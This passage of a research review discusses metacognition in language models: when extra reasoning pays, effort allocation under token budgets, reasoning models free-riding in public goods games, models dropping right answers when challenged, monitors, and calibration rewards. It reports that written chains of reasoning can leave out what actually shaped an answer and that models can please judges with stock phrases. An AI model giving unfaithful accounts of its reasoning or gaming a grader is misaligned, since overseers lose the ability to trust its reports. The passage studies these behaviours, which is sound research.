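A model can use the same comparison to choose a method. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, and the model can answer from memory and be right 80% of the time with no deduction, write out its steps and be right 86% of the time with a 2-point deduction, or write and run a program and be right 95% of the time with a 12-point deduction. The net values are 80, 84 and 83, so it should write out its steps. If a right answer were worth 1,000 points, the values would be 800, 858 and 938, and it should write the program.

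A real agent has to estimate all these figures, which also takes thought. It therefore needs a quick way to predict what further thinking would achieve, such as drawing on its experience with similar problems.

### Training a model to reason only when it pays

De Sabbata and colleagues built a version of the formula into training. They rewarded a model for each chain of thought as follows:

reward = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − γ × length(z)

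Here x is the question, z is the chain of thought, y is the right answer, p is the probability the model assigns to it, and γ sets the penalty for each token. A chain is rewarded if it raises the probability of the right answer by enough to outweigh the penalty for its length. Because the formula uses logarithms, raising the probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, whereas the value of computation does not treat these increases as equal.

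The researchers had two small Llama models write four reasoning chains for each question on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They kept the chains with above-average rewards, trained the models on them, and repeated this for five rounds. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any chain leading to the right answer, regardless of length.

| Method | Llama 3B: accuracy | Llama 3B: tokens written | Llama 8B: accuracy | Llama 8B: tokens written |
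|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

The new method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one. Accuracy was slightly higher too, but the margins of error overlap.

Metareasoning would mean using fewer tokens selectively, so De Sabbata and colleagues also compared easy questions, which the untrained model could answer without a chain of thought, with hard ones. The trained models reduced their reasoning more on the easy questions, by up to about half. This is some evidence that they choose how much to reason, but they may have learned only that mathematics needs working and common-sense questions don't. A better test would compare easy and hard questions of the same type. The models came out in 2024 and are tiny by current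 standards, so the experiment is mainly interesting as an early demonstration.

### Who sets the effort

With later reasoning models, a person often chooses how much effort the model puts into reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high settings, and users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can limit the number of tokens it uses for thinking. A developer can also use a router, a separate program that reads each question and selects a model or setting for it. Otherwise, the model determines how long it reasons by when it ends its chain of thought.

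When a router sends a hard question to a slower model, the choice is evidence about the router, not about either model. Similarly, in Wang's delegation experiment, failures fell most when a separate program made the decision. To test what a model can do by itself, researchers have to keep the setting fixed, leave out any router, and check whether the model still spends its effort where it is most useful.

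Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, ran such a test as an exam with 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, visible point values, and one token budget for all the questions. The model could take the questions in any order, skip some, and return to others. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which they ran themselves, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

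In such an exam, a model that uses tokens on one question gives up the points it could have earned with them on another. Suppose the budget is 3,000 tokens. The first question is worth 5 points and takes 2,500 tokens, the second is worth 10 and takes 1,000, and the third is worth 8 and takes 1,500. A model that works in order will solve only the first and score 5, while one that skips the first can solve the other two and score 18.

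The models mostly worked in order. The correlation between a question's place in the exam and when a model worked on it was 0.68. Fan and colleagues also measured what predicted the number of tokens a question received:

| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
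| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models did spend more tokens on harder questions, but the difference shrank as the budget became tighter. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models carried on with a hard question once they had started it, rather than deciding in advance which questions deserved more work. In the 20-question exams, the five open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%.

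Working in order is reasonable when all the questions are worth the same and nobody knows which are hard. A model writing one long chain of reasoning also may not be able to track how little of its budget is left. Neither reason explains why the point values had almost no effect, since they were clearly visible.

When the researchers told the models that questions might differ in difficulty and cost, and asked them to plan wisely, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour the more valuable or easier questions. This counts against the idea that the models had the skill and only needed a reminder. However, the instruction was vague, and telling the models to start with the questions that offer the most points for the least work might have been more effective. None of the seven models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the leading models may allocate their effort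 better.

### When more thinking makes the answer worse

For an ideal reasoner, the only drawback of further thought is the time and computation it takes. More thought can't make its decisions worse on average, because it changes its mind only when the new decision is better in light of what it has learned. A language model, however, can reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one, as the models in the 2024 study of pushback did when researchers asked them to think again. If rechecking 100 answers corrects three mistakes but spoils five right answers, it leaves two fewer right answers, so it would be a bad idea even if it took no time or computation.

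The benefit depends heavily on the task. Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) had models reflect on their answers and found gains of up to 220% in mathematics, but mixed or negative effects in translation and in writing SQL database queries. The 220% is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 20% to 64%, so gains this large are possible only where the starting score is low. De Sabbata and colleagues cite an analysis of over 100 papers in which chains of thought helped with mathematics and logic but brought only marginal gains elsewhere.

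One possible reason is that a model can often check a calculation by working backwards from the result, but it can't check a translation this way. A model that rereads a good translation without a clear standard to judge it by may replace a natural phrase with a more literal one. If so, a model that chose well when to reflect would do so on the calculation but not on the translation.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on open-ended tasks in which they had to produce several valid items, critique their attempt and try again. Reflection led to only modest gains, and reasoning models did no better than others. The paper also recorded whether a second attempt failed in the same way as the first. This is useful because a model that retries at random will sometimes succeed without having understood its mistake, but only a model that has identified the mistake should avoid repeating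 it more often than chance would predict.

### Reasoning and free-riding

In economic games, longer reasoning can also change how a model treats others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared project that benefits everyone. A model was one of four players, who each had 100 points. It could contribute all its points or keep them all. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided the total equally among the four players.

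If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player who keeps her points while the other three contribute ends up with 250, and one who contributes alone ends up with 50. Li and Shirado asked each model to play 100 times:

| Ordinary model | Times it contributed | Reasoning model | Times it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
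| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, but the models in the first three pairs differ in training as well as in how long they reason. The Claude pair is a cleaner comparison because it is one model with its thinking switched off and on, and the difference there was only six points. DeepSeek-V3's low score also shows that non-reasoning models do not always contribute much.

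Li and Shirado also compared GPT-4o with and without written reasoning. Its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when it wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first decision also cut the rate by more than half. In one trial, its last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although nobody had told it to be selfish. So extra reasoning can make a model much less cooperative, but it did not have that effect on Claude.

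The researchers also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds together. In groups with two of each, the share of players contributing started at 57.5% and settled below 50%, as GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within these groups, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. This gap seems exaggerated, because contributions are only doubled, so a group that fully cooperates can earn at most twice what it would earn if everyone kept their points. The totals may leave out the points that players kept. If those were included, a group in which 20% contribute would average 120 points per player per round, compared with nearly 200 for the GPT-4o groups.

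*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game that allows players to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens per round. They could contribute any number of them to a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Before each round, each agent chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or one whose members could not. Punishing another agent cost 1 token and took 3 away from that agent.

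| Agents | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riders (contributed 5 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar game contributed 18.3 on average. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary one, but o3-mini contributed more at higher effort, so the amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Differences in training may matter more. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. In that o3-mini run, agents also earned the least, about 37 tokens each per round, which is less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed.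 Their frequent use of punishment may be part of the reason.

The agents also explained their decisions. Those that gradually stopped cooperating were much more likely to mention game theory or the advantages of free-riding, while those that became more cooperative tended to argue for the common good. These explanations match what the agents did, though they don't prove what caused the decisions.

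### Whether keeping the money is a mistake

The reasoning models may have been right. In Li and Shirado's game, a contribution of 100 points returns only 50 to the player who makes it, whatever the others do. In a single round, a player who wants as many points as possible should therefore keep hers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make the same point about their own game with a formula for an agent's earnings before any rewards and punishments:

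earnings = (e − c) + α × (total contributions) / N

Here e is what the agent starts with, c is what it contributes, α is the multiplier and N is the size of the group. For each token it contributes, the agent gets back α/N tokens, or about 0.23 with a multiplier of 1.6 and seven agents in one group. Contributing nothing is therefore the Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its choice alone. On this view, the ordinary models' contributions were generous or careless, and the reasoning models calculated the payoff correctly.

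But the sum is correct only for a player who cares about nothing but her own points and will not meet the others again. Neither team told the models what to aim for, so a model that tried to maximise its own points had supplied that goal itself. Li and Shirado also told the models that future interaction was uncertain, and the agents in the longer game did meet again. Meeting again makes cooperation more attractive only if others respond to what an agent does. In the longer game, the researchers gave the agents new names every round, which made it hard to build a reputation, although the group could still react to how much its members had contributed.

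Always contributing is not wise either, because free-riders can exploit it. A model needs to recognize which situation it is in. To test this, researchers could tell the model in some trials that it will play once with strangers for its own gain, and in others that it will play many rounds for the good of the group. A model that adapted would keep its points in the first case and contribute in the second. A model that always contributed or always kept its points would do well in only one case.

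Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, came closer to this by varying the partner. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, she earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The models played 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or exploitative. The researchers measured how much more often a model cooperated with the generous ones:

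discrimination = cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with exploitative partners

By this measure, the three reasoning models were more adaptable than the two ordinary ones, averaging 0.29 against −0.03. The ordinary models hardly distinguished between the partners. In a separate single-round test with no information about the partner, the reasoning models also cooperated more often (60% against 20%), the opposite of Li and Shirado's result. All five were small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

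The reasoning models still tended to overlook how their current move could affect the partner's next one. Qwen3-8B often calculated its expected score for only one round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. The algebra is right, but it treats p as fixed. Against a partner who copies the model's previous move, cooperating for all 30 rounds would earn 90 points, compared with 5 + 29 = 34 for always defecting.

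Jung and colleagues then added a short reminder that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. Discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80 in the reasoning model they tested, apparently Qwen3-8B. The model kept cooperating with generous partners and quickly stopped cooperating with exploitative ones. The reminder did not help an ordinary model.

This pattern fits a metacognitive weakness, because the model could reason about the whole game but did not always do so until prompted. However, the reminder also pointed out the mistake in the model's calculation, so choosing the right time frame without such a hint would be better evidence of context-adaptability. The detailed result also comes from one small model in a two-player game, so it does not show that a reminder would restore cooperation among the larger models in the public goods games.

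### Changing strategy when the limits change

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026), the philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein proposes a more general test of whether a system manages its own reasoning. He starts from resource-rationality, which judges a strategy by how well it serves a given goal in a given environment. For example, a shortcut may be the best choice with a minute left but a poor one with an hour. He defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when those resources change.

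A researcher could apply the test by asking a model to add up a long list of prices, first with a large token budget and then with a small one. The model should add the prices exactly at first, switch to rounding each price and estimating the total when the budget shrinks, and return to exact addition when the researcher restores the budget. A model that always added exactly would run out of tokens halfway down the list on the small budget, and one that always rounded would be needlessly inaccurate on the large one.

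Liu and colleagues summarize meta-reflection in terms of the task's constraints, but Fleig-Goldstein means limits inside the system, such as how much it can compute or remember. The difference affects what would count as a fair test. Telling a model that a game now has 30 rounds changes its task, while cutting its token budget limits how much it can compute.

Fan and colleagues' exams are close to such a test, since longer exams put more pressure on the budget. The models did badly by this standard, because they followed the printed order just as closely with 20 questions as with five, although they could no longer reach most of the later ones. As the budget tightened, a system that passed would have started to skip questions that would use a lot of it.

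Fleig-Goldstein is concerned with commitment as well as efficient reasoning. He argues that meta-reflection towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to it, and that a system can be held accountable for breaking a norm only if it is committed to that norm. Behaving as the norm requires is not enough for commitment. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games, but this could be a habit that stops when someone asks for 15 steps of reasoning. If its usual approach stopped working, a system committed to cooperation would look for another way to sustain it, such as withholding contributions from a partner who exploited the system.

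Researchers can test the proposal by observing behaviour, without first having to decide whether the system has beliefs or desires. But a behavioural test is also easier to satisfy in ways that seem beside the point. A developer could add a router that switched to a less demanding method whenever the budget fell below a set level, and the whole system would adapt as long as the developer had foreseen that kind of change. Fleig-Goldstein can answer that this would be a weak commitment, because he measures a commitment's strength by the limits under which the system stops performing as well as it could. A test would therefore need limits that nobody had prepared the system for. Even then, many people would doubt that adapting to a smaller budget makes it appropriate to blame a system, and his argument that it does is philosophical and draws on cases involving people, animals and machines.

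## Ways to build the strategies into a language model

The reminder that helped Qwen3-8B choose when to cooperate was a prompt, which is text given to an already trained model. Prompts are the shallowest way to build in a metacognitive strategy because they leave the network unchanged. A developer can also add a monitor, which is a separate program or model that tracks the first model's work, or train the network itself.

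### Prompting a model to check its first judgment

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, wrote one of the earliest prompts of this kind. It tells the model to go through five steps in a single reply:

1. explain what the text means;
2. make a preliminary judgment;
3. assess that judgment critically, and reassess it if unsure;
4. give a final decision with reasons;
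5. state its confidence from 0% to 100%.

In one example, a model had to determine whether "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" ask the same thing. It first identified that one question is about several beaches and the other about one. On reassessment, it concluded that both ask for essentially the same information, and gave its confidence as 95%.

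Wang and Zhao tried the prompt on four models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with ten sets of language tasks. Average scores were 4.8% to 6.4% higher, in relative terms, than with an ordinary instruction to think step by step. The largest gains were on legal texts. GPT-4's score for spotting unfair contract terms rose from 54.7 to 64.0 out of 100, while its accuracy at recognising paraphrases rose only from 88.9% to 89.9%. They reported the best result from several runs, so a typical user would probably have seen lower scores. Today's reasoning models often reconsider their answers without being told to, so such a prompt may help them less.

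The third step can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. In one example, the model had to decide whether "excite" has the same meaning in "Excite the neurons" and in a sentence about fireworks that excited a crowd. It correctly judged at first that the meanings differ. It then reasoned that both sentences involve triggering a reaction, changed its answer, and reported 90% confidence in the new one. Of the errors Wang and Zhao associated with the prompt, they attributed 68% to overthinking and 32% to overcorrection. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often the prompt changed a right answer to a wrong one.

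The fifth step did little to help users find the mistakes. Across all tasks, the models reported confidence above 75% for 88% of their answers, but only 63% of those answers were right. They also reported high confidence for 83% of their wrong answers. These figures show that the prompt could improve answers without making the models good judges of them, although Wang and Zhao describe the models' self-assessment as fairly accurate.

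### "Could you be wrong?"

A much shorter prompt comes from research on human decisions, which shows that people often judge better after they consider why their first answer might be mistaken. In an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, participants estimated facts, thought about how their estimates could be wrong, and estimated again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy far more than it did when participants just guessed twice.

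The psychologist Thomas Hills (2025) tried the same approach with language models in *Could you be wrong*. He let ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answer a question and then asked it, "Could you be wrong?" In one exchange, he gave it 14 words and told it to assign each to Sara or John without adding any other text. ChatGPT gave Sara all the words about home and family, such as "wedding" and "relatives", and John all those about work. After the follow-up question, it replied that it could be wrong, that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes, and that it could redo the list on another basis.

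Another question concerned an invented illness, Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder. ChatGPT picked one of the proposed high-risk patients even though "I don't know or cannot answer" was among the options. When asked whether it could be wrong, it pointed out that the disorder seemed to be fictional. Hills then invented a different disease to check that ChatGPT had not read about this one, and got a similar result.

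In the third exchange, ChatGPT described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily, or are less satisfied, when they have more options. It presented only the evidence in favour. The follow-up question brought up failed replications and journals' tendency to publish positive results, but ChatGPT still called the effect real under certain conditions. Hills cites an analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of virtually zero.

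These exchanges are good evidence that the model had relevant knowledge it did not use at first. Hills ran each one more than ten times with consistent results, and saw comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But he did not measure how much the prompt improves answers, and he chose three cases in which the first answer was poor. Almost any answer could be wrong, so a model that cannot find its own mistakes could still say yes to "Could you be wrong?" and list general reasons for caution. A fairer test would also ask the question after good answers and count how often the model invents a problem.

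Hills suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. When applied to a moral dilemma, this eventually led ChatGPT to mention omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Hills knew from earlier research that this was the bias to look for. A user who did not know this would have had to pick it out from a growing list of possible biases.

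The model's explanations of its mistakes need checking too. Johnson and colleagues point to evidence that models given metacognitive prompts can make up explanations that do not match how they reached the answer. The list of words supported ChatGPT's statement that it had followed stereotypes, but a user has no such check when the model explains why it recommended a particular treatment.

### When a challenge repairs more than it spoils

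Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects of a challenge, though with different wording. The user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and gave no reason. Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, and counted how often they dropped a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and k is the share of right answers it drops, then

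change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The challenge helps on balance when a is below c / (c + k). The result depended heavily on how long a reply the model could write before it gave its final answer:

| Model and question set | Reply limit in tokens | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
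| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

In 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B with the longer limit corrected about 147 wrong answers and dropped about 90 right ones. With the shorter limit, it corrected about 42 and dropped about 55. The losses of 1.3 and 1.2 points could be due to chance.

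Lee concludes that even an uninformative challenge can help a model that is allowed to reason. But the models had to give their first answers without writing out any reasoning, so replying to the challenge was their first chance to do so. The gain may come from the reasoning rather than the challenge, and a model that reasoned from the start might have needed no challenge. Comparing the challenge with a neutral request, such as "Please explain your answer and then give it again", would show whether the challenge itself helps.

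The formula also shows why such prompts are riskier for a strong model. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and corrects 43% of its wrong answers when challenged. The challenge will lower its accuracy if the model also drops more than about 2.3% of its right answers. Even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Larger models may keep more of their right answers, but Lee tested none above 8 billion parameters.

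Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B less likely to abandon its answers by changing its activations after the challenge. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy stayed the same. Lee then had a program estimate whether each first answer was right and adjust the activations accordingly. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for an ideal program that knew which answers were right, so most of the possible benefit depended on how well the program judged the answers.

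### Why a model may need a second reader

A model seems to check other people's text more readily than its own. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), researchers inserted the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 into a model's answer, and the model ended its reply without correcting it. The model did correct the same statement when it came from a user, so it evidently had the information needed to catch the error.

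*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a similar difference for false claims inside a model's reasoning. A model told to audit its reasoning usually worked through the problem again, but rarely singled out the faulty step and rejected it. It was more likely to rebut the false claim when the researchers labelled it as coming from a user or a tool. The paper suggests that the difference comes from training, in which developers reward models far more for responding to users and tools than to their own thoughts.

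The blind spot is only partial. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model tested sometimes recovered from errors inserted into its working on mathematics problems, including ordinary models with no special training for long reasoning. An error in the middle of a calculation may be easier to correct than one in a finished answer, since the model still has to continue from it and may run into a contradiction. However, Liu and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models reinforced their errors through flawed reflection.

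One remedy is to present the draft as someone else's work to a second model, or to the same model in a fresh conversation. This would avoid the bias that Gemma showed towards its own answers when Kumaran and colleagues left its first answer in view. It could also create the opposite problem, because the reviewing model may object to a good draft and the model that wrote it may then give in too easily.

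A monitor's false alarms matter most when the model is usually right. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and its monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers but also 10% of the right ones. The monitor will catch 40 of the 50 mistakes and flag 95 correct answers, so about 70% of its warnings will be false. This may be acceptable if a warning only triggers a quick database search. If a warning makes the model change its answer, accuracy could fall sharply.

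### A thinker and a talker

*MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025), unrelated to Wang's delegation test of the same name, describes a more elaborate system meant to help a chatbot remember what matters about a user during a long conversation. One part, the talker, writes the replies, and another, the thinker, keeps notes between replies. Both are language models following different instructions.

Suppose that a user mentions a trauma related to avalanches, talks about other things for a while, and then asks about a skiing trip in the Alps. At each turn, the system does the following:

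1. The talker answers at once, using the latest version of a private note. On the first turn there is no note yet.
2. After the reply, the thinker writes down thoughts under three headings: the user's goals, reasoning about the conversation, and facts to remember.
3. A second component of the thinker, the controller, combines these thoughts with the old note into a new one of at most about 3,000 tokens.
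4. The talker receives the new note for its next reply.

The controller does not receive the conversation itself, so it must select what to keep from the thoughts and the old note. In the skiing example, the talker replies that it is happy to help but is concerned about the trip because of the user's trauma.

Hsing tested the system with seven models on 337 conversations from a benchmark called CuRaTe, in which a chatbot has to respect a user's safety needs despite distractions. Another language model judged the replies. The average success rate rose from 69% to 84%. Hsing also tested the two components of the thinker separately:

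| Model | Alone | With thoughts only | With controller only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 73% | 79% | 83% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 72% | 71% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 72% | 83% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 78% | 87% | 82% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the rewritten note. With the controller alone, the seven models averaged about 81%, a gain of 12 points compared with 15 for the full system. Claude did better without the separate thoughts. Claude's built-in extended reasoning raised its success rate only to 77%. Hsing attributes this to the model discarding that reasoning after each reply, whereas the note remains available.

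The improvement may therefore have more to do with memory than with metacognition. The thinker mainly monitors the user's needs and goals, and the results don't show that it can tell when the talker is likely to be wrong. It also starts only after the talker has replied, so it can't stop a harmful answer before the user sees it. Its thoughts about the skiing question could influence only the next reply, so the talker's warning would have to be based on what the note already said about the trauma. Comparing the thinker with a plain list of facts the user has mentioned would help show whether the more elaborate thinking is necessary.

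The skiing example also shows how a private note can make a guess look like a fact. The thinker speculated that the user might subconsciously want to confront the trauma, be showing poor judgment, or be testing the system. The controller then listed "potentially self-destructive behavior" among the most important facts about the user. But the user might be asking for a friend, or might have recovered. Such a guess could persist, because the next note builds on this one and the controller cannot reread the conversation. An intellectually humble thinker would record it as a guess and prompt the talker to ask the user.

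The extra processing takes about 460 milliseconds and costs between $0.003 and $0.13 per turn, depending on the model. Hsing argues that it fits into the natural pauses of a conversation, so users don't have to wait for it. A ten-turn conversation would cost an extra $0.03 to $1.30. If the 15-point gain held in such conversations, each additional success would cost about $0.20 to $8.70, which could be cheap for a medical advice service but expensive for a film recommendation service. Hsing developed the system and tested it on a single benchmark with models from 2024 and 2025, so its value for current models remains uncertain.

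### Monitors nobody has fully built

Johnson and colleagues list several other designs, most of them speculative. In one, a system could pause whenever its confidence falls below a threshold learned from earlier results, then try again or seek outside verification. This is closer than Hsing's thinker to the control Daphne uses when she calls her colleague, because the system pauses when it doubts its own answer. The design would work only as well as its confidence measure, and would miss mistakes the model is sure about.

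Another design gives each source a reliability score and updates it with experience. For example, a system might start by treating a website as if 8 of its 10 previous claims had been right, a score of 80%. If the next three claims were wrong, the score would fall to 8 out of 13, or about 62%, and the website would have less influence on later answers. Scholten and colleagues describe a failure to discount unreliable sources, which this design could help with. Johnson and colleagues would also lower a source's score when it leads to contradictions. But a contradiction doesn't show which source is wrong, and if three websites copied the same error, the system might lower the score of a fourth that was right.

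Independently trained models could also cross-examine each other before a system releases an answer. This would add a second viewpoint, which a model checking its own work may lack. However, the debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment became more confident as they argued, so the system would need a judge that could recognise the better argument. A majority vote would not be enough if the models had learned the same mistake from similar training text.

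### A reward for candid confidence

Prompts and monitors have to work with whatever self-knowledge the model already has. Training can change it. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the model gets 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. It therefore has no reason to admit doubt, just as it has none under the usual benchmark grading. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence along with its answer and included both in the reward:

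reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of error that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. With full confidence, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. With a confidence of 0.6, a right answer earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and a wrong one loses 0.36.

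Suppose the model's answer has a true chance p of being right. Its expected reward is the reward for a right answer times p, plus the reward for a wrong answer times 1 − p:

expected reward = p × [1 − (q − 1)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²)

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)²

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence, q. It is never negative and is zero when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence matches the model's true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 points for a stated confidence of 60%, 0.27 for 90%, and 0.20 for 100%. Understating confidence also lowers the expected reward, to 0.27 points for a stated confidence of 30%.

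The separate c at the start of the formula rewards the model for being right. Without it, the reward would be −(q − c)², and a model could get the highest possible score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero. With it, that answer scores zero, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right, given with 90% confidence, scores 0.81 on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

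The reward also favours metacognitive sensitivity, though the formula has no separate term for it. The perfectly calibrated Model A, which gave 70% confidence to all ten of its answers, would average 0.7² = 0.49 points. A model that got the same seven right but stated 100% confidence in those and 0% in the other three would average 0.70. In general, the average of p² is higher when a model can separate its likely successes from its likely failures, so a model can score more by learning to do this than by always stating its average accuracy.

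Damani and colleagues report that this training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on both the kinds of questions used in training and other kinds. Ordinary training for right answers made calibration worse. The results on other kinds of questions matter more here, because a model could become well calibrated on one kind by learning how often it gets that kind right. These results suggest that the model has learned something beyond that about when to doubt its answers, although it could still be relying on general signs of difficulty.

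Better confidence estimates do not by themselves lead to better control. A model might state that an answer is 30% likely to be right and give it anyway, as GPT-5.4-mini did in effect on Şenol and colleagues' questions. A developer can add software that withholds answers below a confidence threshold, or reward the model for searching when it is unsure and for stopping when further work would not help. The reward also needs an answer key, and nobody can supply a value for c in the quarrel between Willa's children.

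### Rewarding the strategy along with the answer

Johnson and colleagues' proposals are meant to address such problems. They object that developers usually train models on their outputs, although wisdom lies partly in how someone chooses a strategy. A model can please a judge by adding a stock sentence about the other person's feelings when it has learned only what wise advice looks like.

One of their proposals is to train a model in two steps. It would first learn to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as when to be intellectually humble, and then learn to carry that strategy out. Another is to ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when the combination is right:

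reward = s × o

Here s is 1 if the strategy suits the case and 0 if it does not, and o is defined in the same way for the output. Suppose someone asks whether her father can take ibuprofen with his heart medicine. A model that replies "Which medicine does he take?" might have recognised that the answer depends on the drug, or it might ask a question in response to every medical query. A judge who saw only the reply would reward the model in either case, but one who also saw the strategy could reserve the reward for a model that gave the right reason for asking.

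Nobody appears to have built and tested this proposal in the form Johnson and colleagues describe, and it would not fully solve the problem of imitation. The stated strategy is also an output, so a model could learn to write "the answer depends on which drug he takes" because that sentence earns a reward, while something else determines its reply. Chen and colleagues showed, in an experiment with planted hints, that a written chain of reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

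Researchers could test whether the written strategy affects the reply by editing the strategy. They might replace "find out which drug he takes" with "explain the general risk" and let the model continue. If the reply changed accordingly, the strategy would be guiding it. If the model still asked about the drug, the written strategy probably had no effect on the reply, or the model detected that the replacement was a bad idea. Trying several replacements, including some equally sensible ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

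Someone also has to decide which strategy is right. Johnson and colleagues suggest judging a strategy by what a wise person would do, or by whether the model's explanation is acceptable. Wise people can disagree about whether Willa should step in or let her children settle the matter, and a strict answer key would penalise a good approach that its writers had not considered. If researchers scored the output by its result, the proposed reward would also penalise good judgment followed by bad luck. Ron might prepare sensibly for several ways of losing and still lose the election. When outcomes are uncertain, it would be fairer to judge the output by what the model could have known at the time.

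### Whether present architectures can learn this

Johnson and colleagues are unsure whether any amount of training would be enough. They compare this to teaching a squirrel to talk, which fails however much language the squirrel hears because it lacks the necessary brain. In their view, people learn rules of thumb mostly from experience, but the capacity for metacognition is largely a product of evolution. A language model may similarly need a different architecture. They worry in particular about the lack of feedback from later layers to earlier ones and the lack of explicit planning.

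The analogy with evolution is weaker than it looks because training shapes a language model's network almost from scratch. Training therefore has to provide some of what evolution gives the human brain, as well as some of what people gain from experience. Johnson and colleagues offer the division between evolution and experience only as a starting point, and acknowledge that culture and development also affect human metacognition.

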